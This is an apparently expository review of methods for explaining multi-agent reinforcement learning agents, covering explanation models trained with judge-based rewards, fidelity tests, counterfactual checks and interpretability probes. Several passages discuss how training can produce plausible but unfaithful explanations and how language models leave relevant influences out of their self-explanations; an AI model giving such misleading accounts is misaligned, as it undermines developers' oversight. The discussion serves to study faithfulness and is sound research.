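The first of the three groups of tools calculates how much each input, such as a water level, contributed to the action. It approximates Shapley values, treating the inputs as team members. The second group splits the agent's expected future reward by purpose and by time. The third simulates what would have happened under a different voltage, a different style of control or an entirely different control rule.

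For a question about style, such as "why not act more conservatively?", the language model chooses a number α, and a formula alters the recorded actions:

new action now = new action before + α · (original action now − new action before)

Suppose the voltage was 2 a moment ago and the original agent now sets it to 4. With α = 0.3, the altered agent sets it to 2.6, a more cautious change. With α = 1.5, it sets it to 5. The simulator then shows how the water levels and rewards would have developed.

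On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool 97.5% of the time when the prompt contained examples and 96.6% when it contained only descriptions of the tools. The smallest version, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% and 85.0%. Most errors involved questions that fitted more than one tool, such as a request to keep the same action.

These figures measure only whether the system sends a question to the right tool. Kim and colleagues checked the written explanations by discussing a few examples, so it is unknown how often GPT-4.1 misdescribes a correct result. The system also needs the agent's neural network and a simulator, which is much more than black-box access. Applying it to a team would be harder, because simulating a different choice by the engineer also requires simulating the medic's response.

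## Training a network to write explanations

A ready-made language model has the same biases whichever agent it explains. GPT-4, for example, tends to describe what a sensible rescuer would do. Further training on a particular team might correct such biases, but ordinary supervised training needs thousands of situations paired with correct explanations, and a log of play contains only states, actions and rewards.

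People can write the missing explanations. Saulières describes work by Ehsan and colleagues, who had users explain individual state-action pairs and then trained a model on the results. Collecting explanations this way is slow, and it yields the reasons a person would have had for the action. Suppose the engineer passes rubble because its network reacts to the medic's absence. An annotator who writes "it wants to finish exploring first" teaches the model a false explanation, and nobody can detect the mistake from the data.

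### Training data from hand-written rules

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) found no public collection of explanations for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, so they generated their own with hand-written rules for *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System*. Despite the paper's title, they explained only one agent, the player's character in the video game Ms. Pacman. The ghosts appear in the explanations only as objects to avoid or eat.

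The rules start from the saliency of each object, which measures how much the object affects the agent's value estimate. A program paints the object over with the background colour and recalculates the estimate:

saliency of object o = Q(s without o, a) − Q(s, a)

If the estimate for moving left is 10 and rises to 14 without a certain ghost, the ghost's saliency is 4. If it falls to 9 without a certain dot, the dot's saliency is −1. The program reverses the sign for anything worth eating, so that a positive score always means an influence in the expected direction. It then builds a sentence:

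1. Ignore objects far from Ms. Pacman.
2. Of the ghosts, cherries and large pellets, keep up to four with the highest positive scores. Add at most one ordinary dot.
3. Separate the objects that fit the move (food that she approaches, ghosts that she avoids) from those that don't.
4. If there are objects of both kinds, give the first as the reason and the second as a side effect. For example, she moves left to eat a dot and as a result gets closer to two ghosts.
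5. If no object fits the move, write nothing.

The rules produced a sentence for fewer than a quarter of the frames. To cover the rest, Wang and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder network on about 19,400 of these sentences from 30 games. The encoder turns the last five screens, Ms. Pacman's positions and the saliency map into lists of numbers. The decoder produces the explanation one word at a time, and an attention mechanism sets how much each of the three inputs counts towards the next word. Training raises the probability of the words in the rule-generated sentences.

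The network scored 0.83 on the training games and 0.50 on three new games under BLEU-4, which measures the overlap of words and short phrases with a reference sentence on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy of the actions named in its sentences was 92% on the training games and above 64% on the new ones. In one published example, Ms. Pacman is moving up according to the rules but left according to the network.

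A version of the network that received only the screens scored 0.49, almost as much as the full version. The saliency map, which this version did not receive, is the only input calculated from the agent's value estimates. The network could apparently get most of its score by learning which sentences usually go with which screens.

BLEU can't detect this because it measures similarity to a reference text. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that such similarity favours the expected explanation even when the model being explained did something else.

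The rules also remove odd behaviour from the training data. If the agent had mistakenly learned to value a dangerous ghost, that ghost would get a negative score and be dropped at step 2. If a move only took Ms. Pacman towards danger and away from food, step 5 would discard it. The network therefore learns from moves that make sense and describes all other moves in the same terms, so a developer looking for faults would get reassuring explanations of strange behaviour.

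### Rewarding explanations that reveal the action

In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang and colleagues (2026) train an explanation model by reinforcement learning, so they need a reward for each explanation instead of a correct example. The reward depends on whether a reader could work out the agent's action from the text. Action inferability is the share of explanations that pass this test.

Their main test on a team uses a StarCraft battle of five units against six. They trained the units with MAPPO, a standard method for teams, and recorded 2,000 trajectories of 30 steps. The explanation model is an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. For each of four consecutive steps, it receives the health, position and weapon readiness of one unit and of every unit that unit can see. It also receives the unit's actions at the first three steps, but not the fourth, and has to write an analysis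 that leads up to the missing action.

The action is deliberately left out of the model's input. If the input showed that the unit had attacked enemy 0, the model could get almost the whole reward from one sentence stating this, and its other sentences would hardly matter.

A second language model, the judge, then receives the situation and the explanation, followed by "Therefore, the missing action is". The program calculates how probable each possible action is as a continuation. It does this after every sentence, and a sentence earns the change that it causes in the probability of the true action a\*:

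rₖ = p(a\* | first k sentences) − p(a\* | first k − 1 sentences)

For an engineer that went east, the rewards might look like this:

| Text so far | Probability of "east" | Reward for the new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 0.25 | |
| + "It has passed two rooms with rubble without clearing them." | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| + "The only unexplored rooms are in the east." | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| + "The medic is far away." | 0.65 | −0.05 |

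The rewards add up to 0.40, the difference between the last probability and the first. An explanation therefore earns no reward if the judge could already predict the action from the situation. The rewards also don't depend on whether the sentences are true, so the sentence about the unexplored rooms would earn 0.35 even if the engineer's network ignored exploration.

### Replacing the judge with a flow

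The judges are small language models, and they make mistakes. One StarCraft explanation described a unit that kept attacking enemy 0, but the judge gave a higher probability to enemy 2. Training directly on such probabilities would penalise an explanation that indicated the right target.

Yang and colleagues therefore train another network to imitate the judges' successful verdicts, and use its output as the reward. A verdict is a list with one number per action. Since different readers would give different lists, the network learns a distribution of verdicts and not a single answer. It is a rectified flow, a type of generative model that turns random noise into realistic samples by moving them along nearly straight lines. To train one, a program draws a random list z₀ from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, takes a real verdict z₁ and picks a point between them:

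zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁, with t between 0 and 1

The network φ has to output the direction from the noise to the verdict, and the standard loss is its mean squared error:

L = E ‖φ(t, zₜ) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

If the random number for "east" is 0.1 and the judge's number is 0.7, the correct output for "east" is 0.6 at every point between them. After training, the program gets a new verdict by starting from fresh noise and using the network's outputs to move it from t = 0 to t = 1. An attention layer gives the flow access to the explanation model's internal representation of the situation and the text, so the verdict depends on both.

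The whole procedure alternates between the two networks:

1. Fine-tune the explanation model on ready-made explanations.
2. Let it write three explanations for each training situation.
3. Keep those from which the judge infers the true action.
4. Train the flow on the judges' verdicts for these explanations.
5. Train the explanation model by reinforcement learning, with rewards from the flow.
6. Return to step 2 for a second round.

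Further rounds brought little improvement. The procedure took 14 to 30 hours on four graphics processors, depending on the task, while step 1 alone took at most an hour.

The ready-made explanations in step 1 come from OpenAI's o1-mini, which received the true action and had to justify it without naming it. This makes up for the shortage of labels, but o1-mini had no more information than a human annotator would about why the unit acted as it did. Without this step, action inferability in StarCraft fell from 76% to 46%.

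Because the flow trains only on successes, it could learn to favour the true action regardless of the explanation. Yang and colleagues tested this on explanations that the judges had rejected. The flow picked the true action about 80% of the time when the rejection was a mistake, but only about 5% of the time when the explanation did point to a wrong action. The reward therefore depends on the text, at least to the extent that the text points to a particular action.

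### The error bound

The paper also offers a theorem about how far the flow's verdicts can be from those of people. It assumes that a language model's verdict is a human verdict plus random noise. The noise is normally distributed with a mean of zero and has the same standard deviation σᵣ for each of the |A| actions. The theorem measures distance by the quadratic Wasserstein distance W₂, which is roughly how far one has to move the points of one distribution, on average, to turn it into the other. With the flow, the claimed bound is

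W₂ ≤ ε + L · √|A| · |σ − σᵣ|

and without it

W₂ ≤ ε + √|A| · σᵣ

Here ε is the error in fitting the judges' verdicts, and σ is the noise level that the builder chose for the flow. L is now the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the flow can magnify a difference between two starting points. With nine actions, σᵣ = 1, σ = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the bounds are

with the flow: 0.1 + 1 · 3 · 0.2 = 0.7

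without the flow: 0.1 + 3 · 1 = 3.1

According to the theorem, then, a builder who guesses the judges' noise to within 20% can remove most of the possible error.

The first bound is wrong, however. Suppose the builder guesses the noise exactly and the flow fits the verdicts perfectly, so that σ = σᵣ and ε = 0. The bound then gives a distance of zero from human verdicts. But a perfectly fitted flow reproduces the judges' noisy distribution, which it trained on. That distribution is 3 away from the human one by the paper's own formula for the second case. The proof wrongly sets this distance to zero because the noise has a mean of zero. Such noise still spreads the verdicts out, and W₂ includes that spread. With the missing term restored, the bound in the example is 3.7, which is worse than the bound without the flow.

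The assumption that the noise has a mean of zero is also doubtful, because it rules out errors that the judges share. If all of them expect units to play sensibly, their verdicts on a badly trained unit will be wrong in the same direction, and no method that uses only their verdicts can correct that.

So the case for the flow rests on the experiments. In these, inferability was almost the same at very different noise levels, 77.2% with σ² = 0.5 and 76.1% with σ² = 5. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theory, but their bound grows with the error in σ, so it gives no reason to expect such similar results.

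### Results in StarCraft

To score the finished models, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o infer the action from each explanation. They repeated the test for the three best methods after masking every explicit statement of the action:

| How the explanation model was trained | Action inferability | With stated actions masked |
|---|---|---|
| Flow rewards | 0.764 | 0.743 |
| ReFT (worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning) | 0.722 | 0.696 |
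| KTO (explanations labelled good or bad) | 0.721 | 0.702 |
| DPO (pairs of better and worse explanations) | 0.713 | |
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 0.653 | |
| Judges' probabilities as direct rewards | 0.640 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.582 | |

The flow improves on direct judge rewards by 12 percentage points and on the best rival by 4. The table gives no margins of error, so the second difference is less certain. (The untuned o3-mini scored 0.455, but it is much weaker than current models.)

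Other results make it more likely that the advantage comes from the reward. When the rival methods were trained on data filtered in the same way, the best of them reached 0.713. The gains also appeared with two other language models, Qwen and Gemma. Flow rewards raised the score of Gemma, which has only two billion parameters, from 0.536 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.731.

The researchers also tested simpler versions of the method. Giving a single reward at the end of the explanation, instead of one per sentence, lowered the score only slightly, to 0.752. Removing the attention layer lowered it to 0.662, barely above the 0.640 for direct judge rewards. The flow therefore contributes little without this layer, and most of the improvement depends on the reward network using it to process the situation and the explanation.

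All these figures concern the actions of one unit at a time. The model's input includes the positions of the other allies, but only that unit's actions. To explain that a marine attacks enemy 0 because its teammates are doing the same, the model would have to infer their targets from positions and falling health. Inferability doesn't measure whether such claims are correct.

### Household robots and exam questions

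The second test on a team uses AI2-THOR, a simulated home. Two to four robots with different skills share a task, such as turning on the television and putting a keychain on the coffee table. Yang and colleagues expanded an existing set of eight such tasks to 59 with the help of GPT-4o, and held back 30% of them for testing. Here they measured how often the robots completed the task:

| | Success rate |
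|---|---|
| Flow rewards | 70.2% |
| o3-mini, untuned | 67.7% |
| ReFT | 64.2% |
| KTO | 62.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.7% |

The test had about 18 tasks, so the lead over o3-mini is less than one task. The measure also has little to do with explanation. The prompt asks the model to help the robots break the task into actions, and the model answers by recommending what a robot should do next. A high success rate means that the recommendations were good, but it isn't evidence about why an already trained robot acts as it does.

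The two remaining tests also have no agent whose reasons could be explained. They use multiple-choice questions about law, medicine, accounting, psychology and mathematics, and the "decision" to explain is the correct answer. The method raised inferability on these tests too, to 0.772 and 0.804, by teaching the model to argue for correct answers. In one example, training improved the model's medical reasoning. The model first blamed a patient's numbness on a filter in a vein, and after training it correctly blamed a compressed nerve. Since the method works equally well with and without an agent to explain, in StarCraft it may mostly be teaching the model to predict good moves.

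### A correct guess with an invented reason

The central objection to the method is that the reward depends only on which action the judge infers, not on whether the explanation is true. The explanation model has to predict the hidden action before it can lead the judge to it, but it can do so with a false explanation. In the earlier example, the engineer in room (1, 0) goes east, where one room has rubble and another is unexplored. "It is going to clear the rubble" and "it is going to explore" both lead the judge to the true action, so both can earn the full reward, although only one can be right. If the judge finds the rubble explanation more natural, training will favour it even for an engineer that ignores rubble.

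A StarCraft example from the paper illustrates the problem. Before the reinforcement learning, the model predicted that a unit would move east to restore its formation. Afterwards, it correctly predicted a move north, but the possible reasons it suggested, "better cover or better line-of-sight", were guesses that would suit almost any move. The record it received contained positions, health and weapon readiness but no terrain, so it had no information about cover.

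*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of MARIO, an earlier method that rewards a rationale for leading an external judge to the correct answer. They think this reward favours plausible justifications and may suppress mention of real biases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) extends the argument to a recent tool for inspecting language models. In this tool, one network describes a model's internal activity in English, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards the first network when the reconstruction is close. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to identify the activity and still be wrong about what that activity does.

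They also note that reconstruction doesn't require readable English, and that the readability comes from the initial fine-tuning and a penalty for departing from it. Yang and colleagues' model likewise gets much of its fluent style from the explanations by o1-mini.

The best direct test of the objection comes from *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, in which Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reason about a choice between two gambles and then predict what share of people would take each. The reward was one minus the prediction error and did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

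A control experiment replaced the human data with choices generated by a single artificial rule. The rule gave gambles with fewer possible outcomes a larger share of the choices, regardless of the amounts and probabilities. If one gamble had one outcome and the other had two, the shares were two thirds and one third. The reward climbed to about 0.97 out of 1, so the model learned to predict the choices almost perfectly. Its reasoning mentioned complexity more often than before, but aversion to complexity rose only from about 16th place to about 6th among the reasons it cited. The model still cited reasons that had played no part in generating the data.

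Zhu and colleagues see the rise as a sign that the explanations adapt to the data, and attribute the rest to the prompt, which still described the task as one about human choices. Their view has some support. When they generated the choices by a more familiar rule, always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, the reasoning came to focus on expected value. On random choices, the model came to predict 50% every time and its text became gibberish.

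When the untrained model was given the trained model's reasoning, the mean squared error of its predictions fell from 0.069 to 0.021. The reasoning therefore contained useful information about the choices, even if a reader could not tell which of the stated reasons were real. Training a language model with a reward for prediction seems to uncover the true reason most easily when the model already assigns that reason a high probability. This is a serious weakness in an interpreter, because developers most need to know about a team's unexpected reasons.

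### What masking does and doesn't settle

Yang and colleagues used a masking test to check whether their explanations scored well merely because they stated the action. When those statements were hidden, the score for GPT-4o's guesses fell by only 2.1 percentage points, so the rest of the text usually indicated the action as well.

Hase and colleagues identify two ways a judge can succeed without a useful explanation, and masking only partly addresses one of them. First, the judge may be able to guess the action from the situation alone. In StarCraft, a unit that has just attacked an enemy will often attack it again. The training reward subtracts the judge's initial probability to account for this, but the reported scores don't include GPT-4o's accuracy without an explanation, so it is unclear how much of the 0.743 score is due to the explanations.

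The second way is leakage, which means that the explanation gives the answer away. An explanation can do that without naming the action. "The unit should now close in on the enemies to its right" still reveals a move east after masking. Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if a judge can predict the answer from it without seeing the situation. They measure the improvement over the no-explanation baseline separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and then average the two:

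LAS = ½ · (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

Suppose a judge correctly guesses 50% of actions from the situation alone. Its accuracy is 95% with 80 leaking explanations and 40% with 20 non-leaking ones. Overall accuracy is 84%, a gain of 34 points. The adjusted score averages the changes in the two groups, (45 − 10) / 2, and is only 17.5 points because the explanations that don't give the action away make the judge worse. By the same test, about 85% to 97% of the human explanations in two standard collections leak, so leakage isn't a fault in itself.

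Hase and colleagues also trained explanation models to help a judge while penalising leakage, which improved the adjusted score in some settings. But even a perfect score on this measure would not answer the central objection that an explanation can help the judge and still be false. The rubble story about the engineer can raise the judge's accuracy without naming a direction, but it is false if the engineer is exploring.

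### Rewards based on changed situations

One reply is that prediction is the right goal but Yang and colleagues test it too narrowly. Their reward covers only the step being explained, where the rubble and exploration stories both predict the engineer's move. *Self-CTRL* (2026) and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) both judge a language model's explanation of its own behaviour by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Such a test would separate the two stories, because if someone removed the rubble from the east, only the rubble story would predict a different move.

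Cheah and colleagues used such changes as a training signal, again for language models that explain their own answers. They insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. The explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions the insertion when the answer changed, or leaves it out when the answer stayed the same, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and it reached 0.69 on a type of question that the model had not trained on. The improvement transferred only weakly to a different type of insertion.

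Supervised training, by contrast, taught the models to predict which insertions would change their answers, but the models still didn't mention those insertions when explaining their answers. A model can evidently leave relevant information it has out of its explanation if it isn't rewarded for including it.

For a team, the program would have to remove the rubble from the simulated building, query the engineer's policy again, and penalise any explanation that cites the rubble if the engineer still goes east. Like DAgger, this requires a policy the builder can query, whereas Yang and colleagues' method can work from recordings. The test would also penalise some true explanations. If the rubble and the unexplored room are each enough to send the engineer east, the engineer will still go east when only one of them is removed, so the reward would teach the model to mention neither.

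## Testing an interpreter against the agents it describes

Removing the rubble from a simulated building, to see whether the engineer still goes east, can serve as a test as well as a training signal. A simulator also lets a researcher run a surrogate in an agent's place, or build agents whose reasons are known in advance. Six tests are possible:

| Test | What the researcher measures | What it requires |
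|---|---|---|
| Per-agent fidelity | how often the interpreter predicts one agent's action | a log |
| Joint fidelity | how often it predicts all the agents' actions at the same step | a log of the whole team |
| Replacing one agent | the team's return when one agent runs as its surrogate | a simulator and the other agents |
| Replacing all agents | the return when every agent runs as its surrogate | a simulator |
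| Changed state | whether the interpreter predicts the action after one fact changes | a simulator and access to the agent |
| Planted reasons | whether the explanation gives the reason that somebody built in | specially built agents |

### From one agent to the whole team

Qian and colleagues write per-agent fidelity as

F = (1/|S|) · Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)], summed over the tested states s in S

The bracket equals 1 if the interpreter π̂ and the agent π choose the same action in state s, and 0 otherwise. Kazhdan and colleagues measured this agreement for their robot soccer rules over 1,000 episodes. The scores were 0.86 for taker 1, 0.68 for taker 2 and 0.84 for taker 3, compared with 0.93 for the single car in Mountain Car. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that a larger set of rules would fit taker 2 better.

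A claim about the team's strategy depends on all three predictions being right at the same time. If the errors are independent, that happens in 0.86 × 0.68 × 0.84 = 49% of steps. But errors may well coincide, for example when the ball is in an unusual place. The separate scores only put limits on the joint fidelity J of n agents:

F₁ + … + Fₙ − (n − 1) ≤ J ≤ the lowest Fᵢ

For the takers, the joint fidelity J lies between 38% and 68%. It is 68% if the rules for takers 1 and 3 fail only at steps where taker 2's rules also fail, and 38% if no two sets of rules ever fail together. Kazhdan and colleagues don't report the actual value, so their account of one taker going for the ball while two spread out may fit most steps or only a minority. The range widens with team size. Ten agents, each with 95% fidelity, could have a joint fidelity anywhere from 50% to 95%.

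Joint fidelity would have exposed the bad pair of trees in the earlier example with targets A and B. Both pairs had a per-agent fidelity of 80%, but joint fidelity is 60% for the bad pair and 80% for the good one. This still understates the difference, because the good pair covered both targets every time and joint fidelity counts its harmless role swaps as errors.

### When 95% agreement loses the mission

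Both kinds of fidelity also count every step equally. Suppose the engineer moves on 38 of a mission's 40 steps and clears rubble on the other 2. A surrogate that predicts every move correctly but never predicts clearing has 95% fidelity. If it replaces the engineer, the medic reaches only the victims who are not under rubble. In the earlier scoring example, that was worth 2 points instead of 10.

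One remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each action, so that the surrogate scores 100% for moving and 0% for clearing. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists this approach for data in which some outcomes are rare. Separate scores don't help if the decisive step is itself a move, such as choosing a corridor when there is time to search only one.

Replacing the agent with its surrogate reveals both mistakes because the return falls. It also reveals drift, since the surrogate must handle situations created by its own errors. Replacing one agent at a time shows whose surrogate is at fault, but competent teammates may make up for its errors. Replacing all of them removes that help, which is why IVIPER's defenders did well when replaced individually but badly when replaced as a pair.

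A good return is weaker evidence that a surrogate is faithful than a bad return is that it isn't, because a surrogate can earn what the agent earns by acting differently or for different reasons. The Ingolstadt trees kept queues shorter than the networks they copied, and the MEASE timetable, which used no observations, won almost as many games as the networks. A surrogate can also resemble a network closely but lose what made the network useful. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found this in regression, where some surrogates with high fidelity to a network predicted the real data worse than linear models fitted directly to the data.

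### Changing one fact

Copies of a policy often fail because they rely on the wrong features. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes two models trained to imitate a human driver. Both had low error on the training data, but only the one that could not see the dashboard drove well on the road. If a dashboard lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes, for instance, a model that sees the lamp can learn to brake when it is on.

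de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, show that giving a copy more information can therefore make it worse. An explanation can get the direction wrong in the same way. In the earlier log where the engineer cleared rubble exactly when the medic was next door, the policy graph gave the medic's presence as the reason. But perhaps the medic had come because the engineer was about to clear.

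The changed-state test can separate such cases:

1. Choose a recorded step and its explanation, such as "the engineer went east because the eastern room was unexplored".
2. Record what the interpreter predicts for the same situation with the eastern room already explored.
3. Set the simulator to that situation and query the engineer's policy.
4. Compare the two actions, and score the cases in which the agent's action changed separately.

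Without the separate score in step 4, an interpreter can score well by ignoring the changes. If the engineer reacts to only 10 of 100 changes, an interpreter that always predicts the original action is right 90% of the time but misses every dependency.

Step 3 is harder when the agent has a memory. The engineer acts on its whole history, so telling it that a room is explored when it remembers otherwise creates a situation that could never occur. The researcher can instead change the building at the start and run the mission again. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) find features that a copy of an agent should ignore by changing only the starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a feature that influences the original. They applied it to two simple control tasks with a single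 agent.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agreement on actions and agreement on causes diverge among eleven language models answering yes-or-no questions about short texts. It compared how strongly each model favoured "yes", then removed one sentence at a time and compared how much the answers shifted. Between two models, the typical squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the shifts. Some of the agreement on answers arises because both models answer correctly, and the gap narrowed or even reversed when the paper allowed for this. Still, a model that gives the same answers as another can be a poor guide to which sentences the other relied on.

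Changing a fact in the state tests only that fact. The test also misses a reason when another reason would have led to the same action by itself. The rubble and the unexplored room would each have sent the engineer east, so removing only one of them would not change the engineer's move.

Planting the reasons avoids this problem because the researcher already knows why each agent acts, as with the hand-written rules for the medic and the engineer. This is the only test in the table that can show directly that an explanation is correct, but an interpreter that succeeds with such agents may not succeed with trained networks.

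### Two policies with the same log

Behind the limits of these tests lies a more general argument, that behaviour underdetermines reasons. Suppose the engineer stands at a junction in the middle of the building, and two policies could be controlling it. The teamwork policy goes east if the medic is in the west, and otherwise goes west. The exploration policy goes east if the eastern rooms are unexplored, and otherwise goes west. In every recorded mission, the medic happened to stay in the west until the eastern rooms were explored and then moved east:

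| | Medic in the west | East unexplored | Teamwork policy | Exploration policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in recorded missions | yes | yes | east | east |
| Late in recorded missions | no | no | west | west |
| New state | yes | no | east | west |

The two policies act alike at every recorded step, so an interpreter can attribute the engineer's choices to either the medic or exploration and have a fidelity of 100%. Testing the engineer in the state in the last row would show which explanation is right, because the policies choose different actions there. More missions of the same kind wouldn't help. A researcher can look for such states by fitting several surrogates with different predicates and querying the agent where they disagree.

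Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found cases of this among trained networks. They calculated an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel, and trained 100 networks to copy it from different random starting weights. A program then worked out what each network would do in every state it could reach. Eighty-two of the networks behaved identically, but when the researchers ranked the inputs by how strongly small changes in them affected each network's output, the rankings differed.

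The rankings alone are modest evidence, because the published ones differ mainly in the order of neighbouring items. All of them have the same four inputs at the top: the taxi's two coordinates, its fuel and whether the task is over. The clearer evidence comes from five of the identical networks that had to complete more jobs than before. These are their chances of completing them all:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
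|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

An interpreter that receives only logs of the five-job task has no basis for explaining these networks differently. Yet network 3 may fail on the sixth job, while network 2 can reliably handle seven. Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations "become underdetermined" when behaviour is identical. They tested single agents and left teams to future work. The problem can arise in more ways in a team, because teammates that trained together tend to be in the same places at the same times, so facts about a teammate coincide with facts about the task.

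Testing two policies in new states can distinguish them only if they behave differently in at least one state. Two networks could choose the same action in every possible state but calculate it differently, and no test of behaviour could then distinguish them.

### Faithful enough for what

Zhang and colleagues reply that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, though they acknowledge that this depends on the purpose and the audience. They also expect their method to work better for broad descriptions, such as that a robot went to the kitchen, than for detailed ones, such as its speed at each moment.

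The reply works for prediction. A medic who needs to know where the engineer will go next can use either explanation of the junction, as long as missions resemble the recorded ones. Fidelity is then the right measure, preferably with more weight on the steps that matter to the medic. The explanation becomes unreliable when the routine changes, for example if the medic stays in the west for a whole mission.

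Debugging is a harder case. Suppose the engineer keeps going back to eastern rooms that it has already explored. A developer who believes the engineer is exploring would look for a fault in how it remembers rooms, when it is actually reacting to the medic. The wrong explanation wastes time, but it also implies a prediction that the developer can check with the new state in the table. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be useful in debugging if the developer treats it as a hypothesis and has access to the agent.

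The reply fails for assurance, where somebody has to decide whether a team is safe to deploy. That decision concerns rare situations which may not be in any log. Suppose an interpreter agrees with the agent in all of n independently sampled states. The highest rate of disagreement p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

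After 1,000 states with no disagreements, the upper bound p on the disagreement rate is 0.3%. A robot that takes 10,000 steps a day could still depart from its explanation up to 30 times a day. Successive steps of one mission resemble each other, so 1,000 logged steps provide less evidence than 1,000 independent samples. The bound also doesn't apply to buildings unlike those in the sample.

### Looking inside the network

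If an agent's behaviour can't show why it acted, the obvious alternative is to examine the network that produced the behaviour. Poupart and colleagues argue for this approach, which they call direct interpretability, partly because distillation takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to the whole of a complex policy. They also hope to use internal methods to identify which agents play similar roles, decode agents' learned messages, and correct faults without retraining. Most of this is proposed research, which they describe as speculative.

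An interpreter's explanations are hard to test because nobody has the true explanation of a trained network to compare them with. Maps of important inputs have known shortcomings, some methods that examine a network's internals produce convincing but false explanations, and the resulting measurements often predict little. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that such methods have mostly succeeded on narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the work on sequences of decisions has mostly used toy environments.

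Examining a network's internals doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to calculate "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every candidate explanation. Many different parts of it reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single part often allowed several interpretations. They also proposed two different algorithms, and when they altered the network's internal activity to test them, it responded exactly as each algorithm would.

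Larger networks have similar problems. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares two ways of disabling neurons in language models, setting their activity to zero and substituting activity from other inputs, which gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. More access to a model can even mislead researchers. Chlenski and colleagues found that the openly available models in their study focused attention on much the same sentences, but this attention hardly predicted which sentences affected the answers.

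Internal evidence may be more useful for checking a particular claim than for producing explanations from scratch. Take the claim that the engineer goes east because the medic is in the west:

1. Check whether anything in the engineer's observations could have revealed the medic's position. If not, the claim is false as an account of the engineer's decision.
2. Train a probe, a simple model that tries to read the medic's position from the network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the network holds the information, though it may not use it.
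3. Run the network on two histories that differ only in the medic's position, and copy the relevant activity from one run into the other. If the engineer's action changes accordingly, the network uses the information.

A negative result at step 3 is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the network may store the same information elsewhere. But the check doesn't require a unique account of the network, since several incompatible accounts might all imply that the medic's position matters.

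Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, tried something similar for whole teams. They trained twelve agents in three groups of four and rewarded the members of each group for choosing the same action. For every pair of agents, they measured how much one network's internal activity revealed about the other's, then divided the agents where these links were weakest. The method recovered the three groups. It also correctly avoided grouping agents that behaved alike without sharing information.

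This could expose an interpreter that infers teamwork from similar behaviour. But the agents in each group also received the same target as an input, and a shared input links the activity of two networks even if neither agent affects the other. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish the effect of a shared input from agents affecting each other.

### Whether the simulators demand teamwork

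An interpreter can correctly describe teamwork only if the agents work together. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examines what 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks require of agents. The researchers trained teams, with and without memory, using two standard methods, and repeated each training run ten times.

To see whether memory matters, they compared the returns of agents with and without it. Their other measures use conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is how much X reveals about Y to somebody who already knows Z. For agents i and j, with actions A, current observations O and past observations and actions τ, the three measures that concern teammates are:

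- **Private information flow,** I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ): what agent i has seen and done helps to predict agent j's action, beyond everything that j itself has seen and done.
- **Synchronous coupling,** I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ): the two agents' simultaneous actions are related in a way that their current observations don't explain.
- **Temporal influence,** the average over time of I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ): agent i's past helps to predict what j does next, beyond j's own past.

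The table gives the number of scenarios in which each property appeared:

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Synchronous coupling | Temporal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle worlds | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| StarCraft-style battles, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| StarCraft-style battles, redesigned maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot bodies with several controllers | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
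| Hanabi, a card game | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, original kitchens | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked, second version | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
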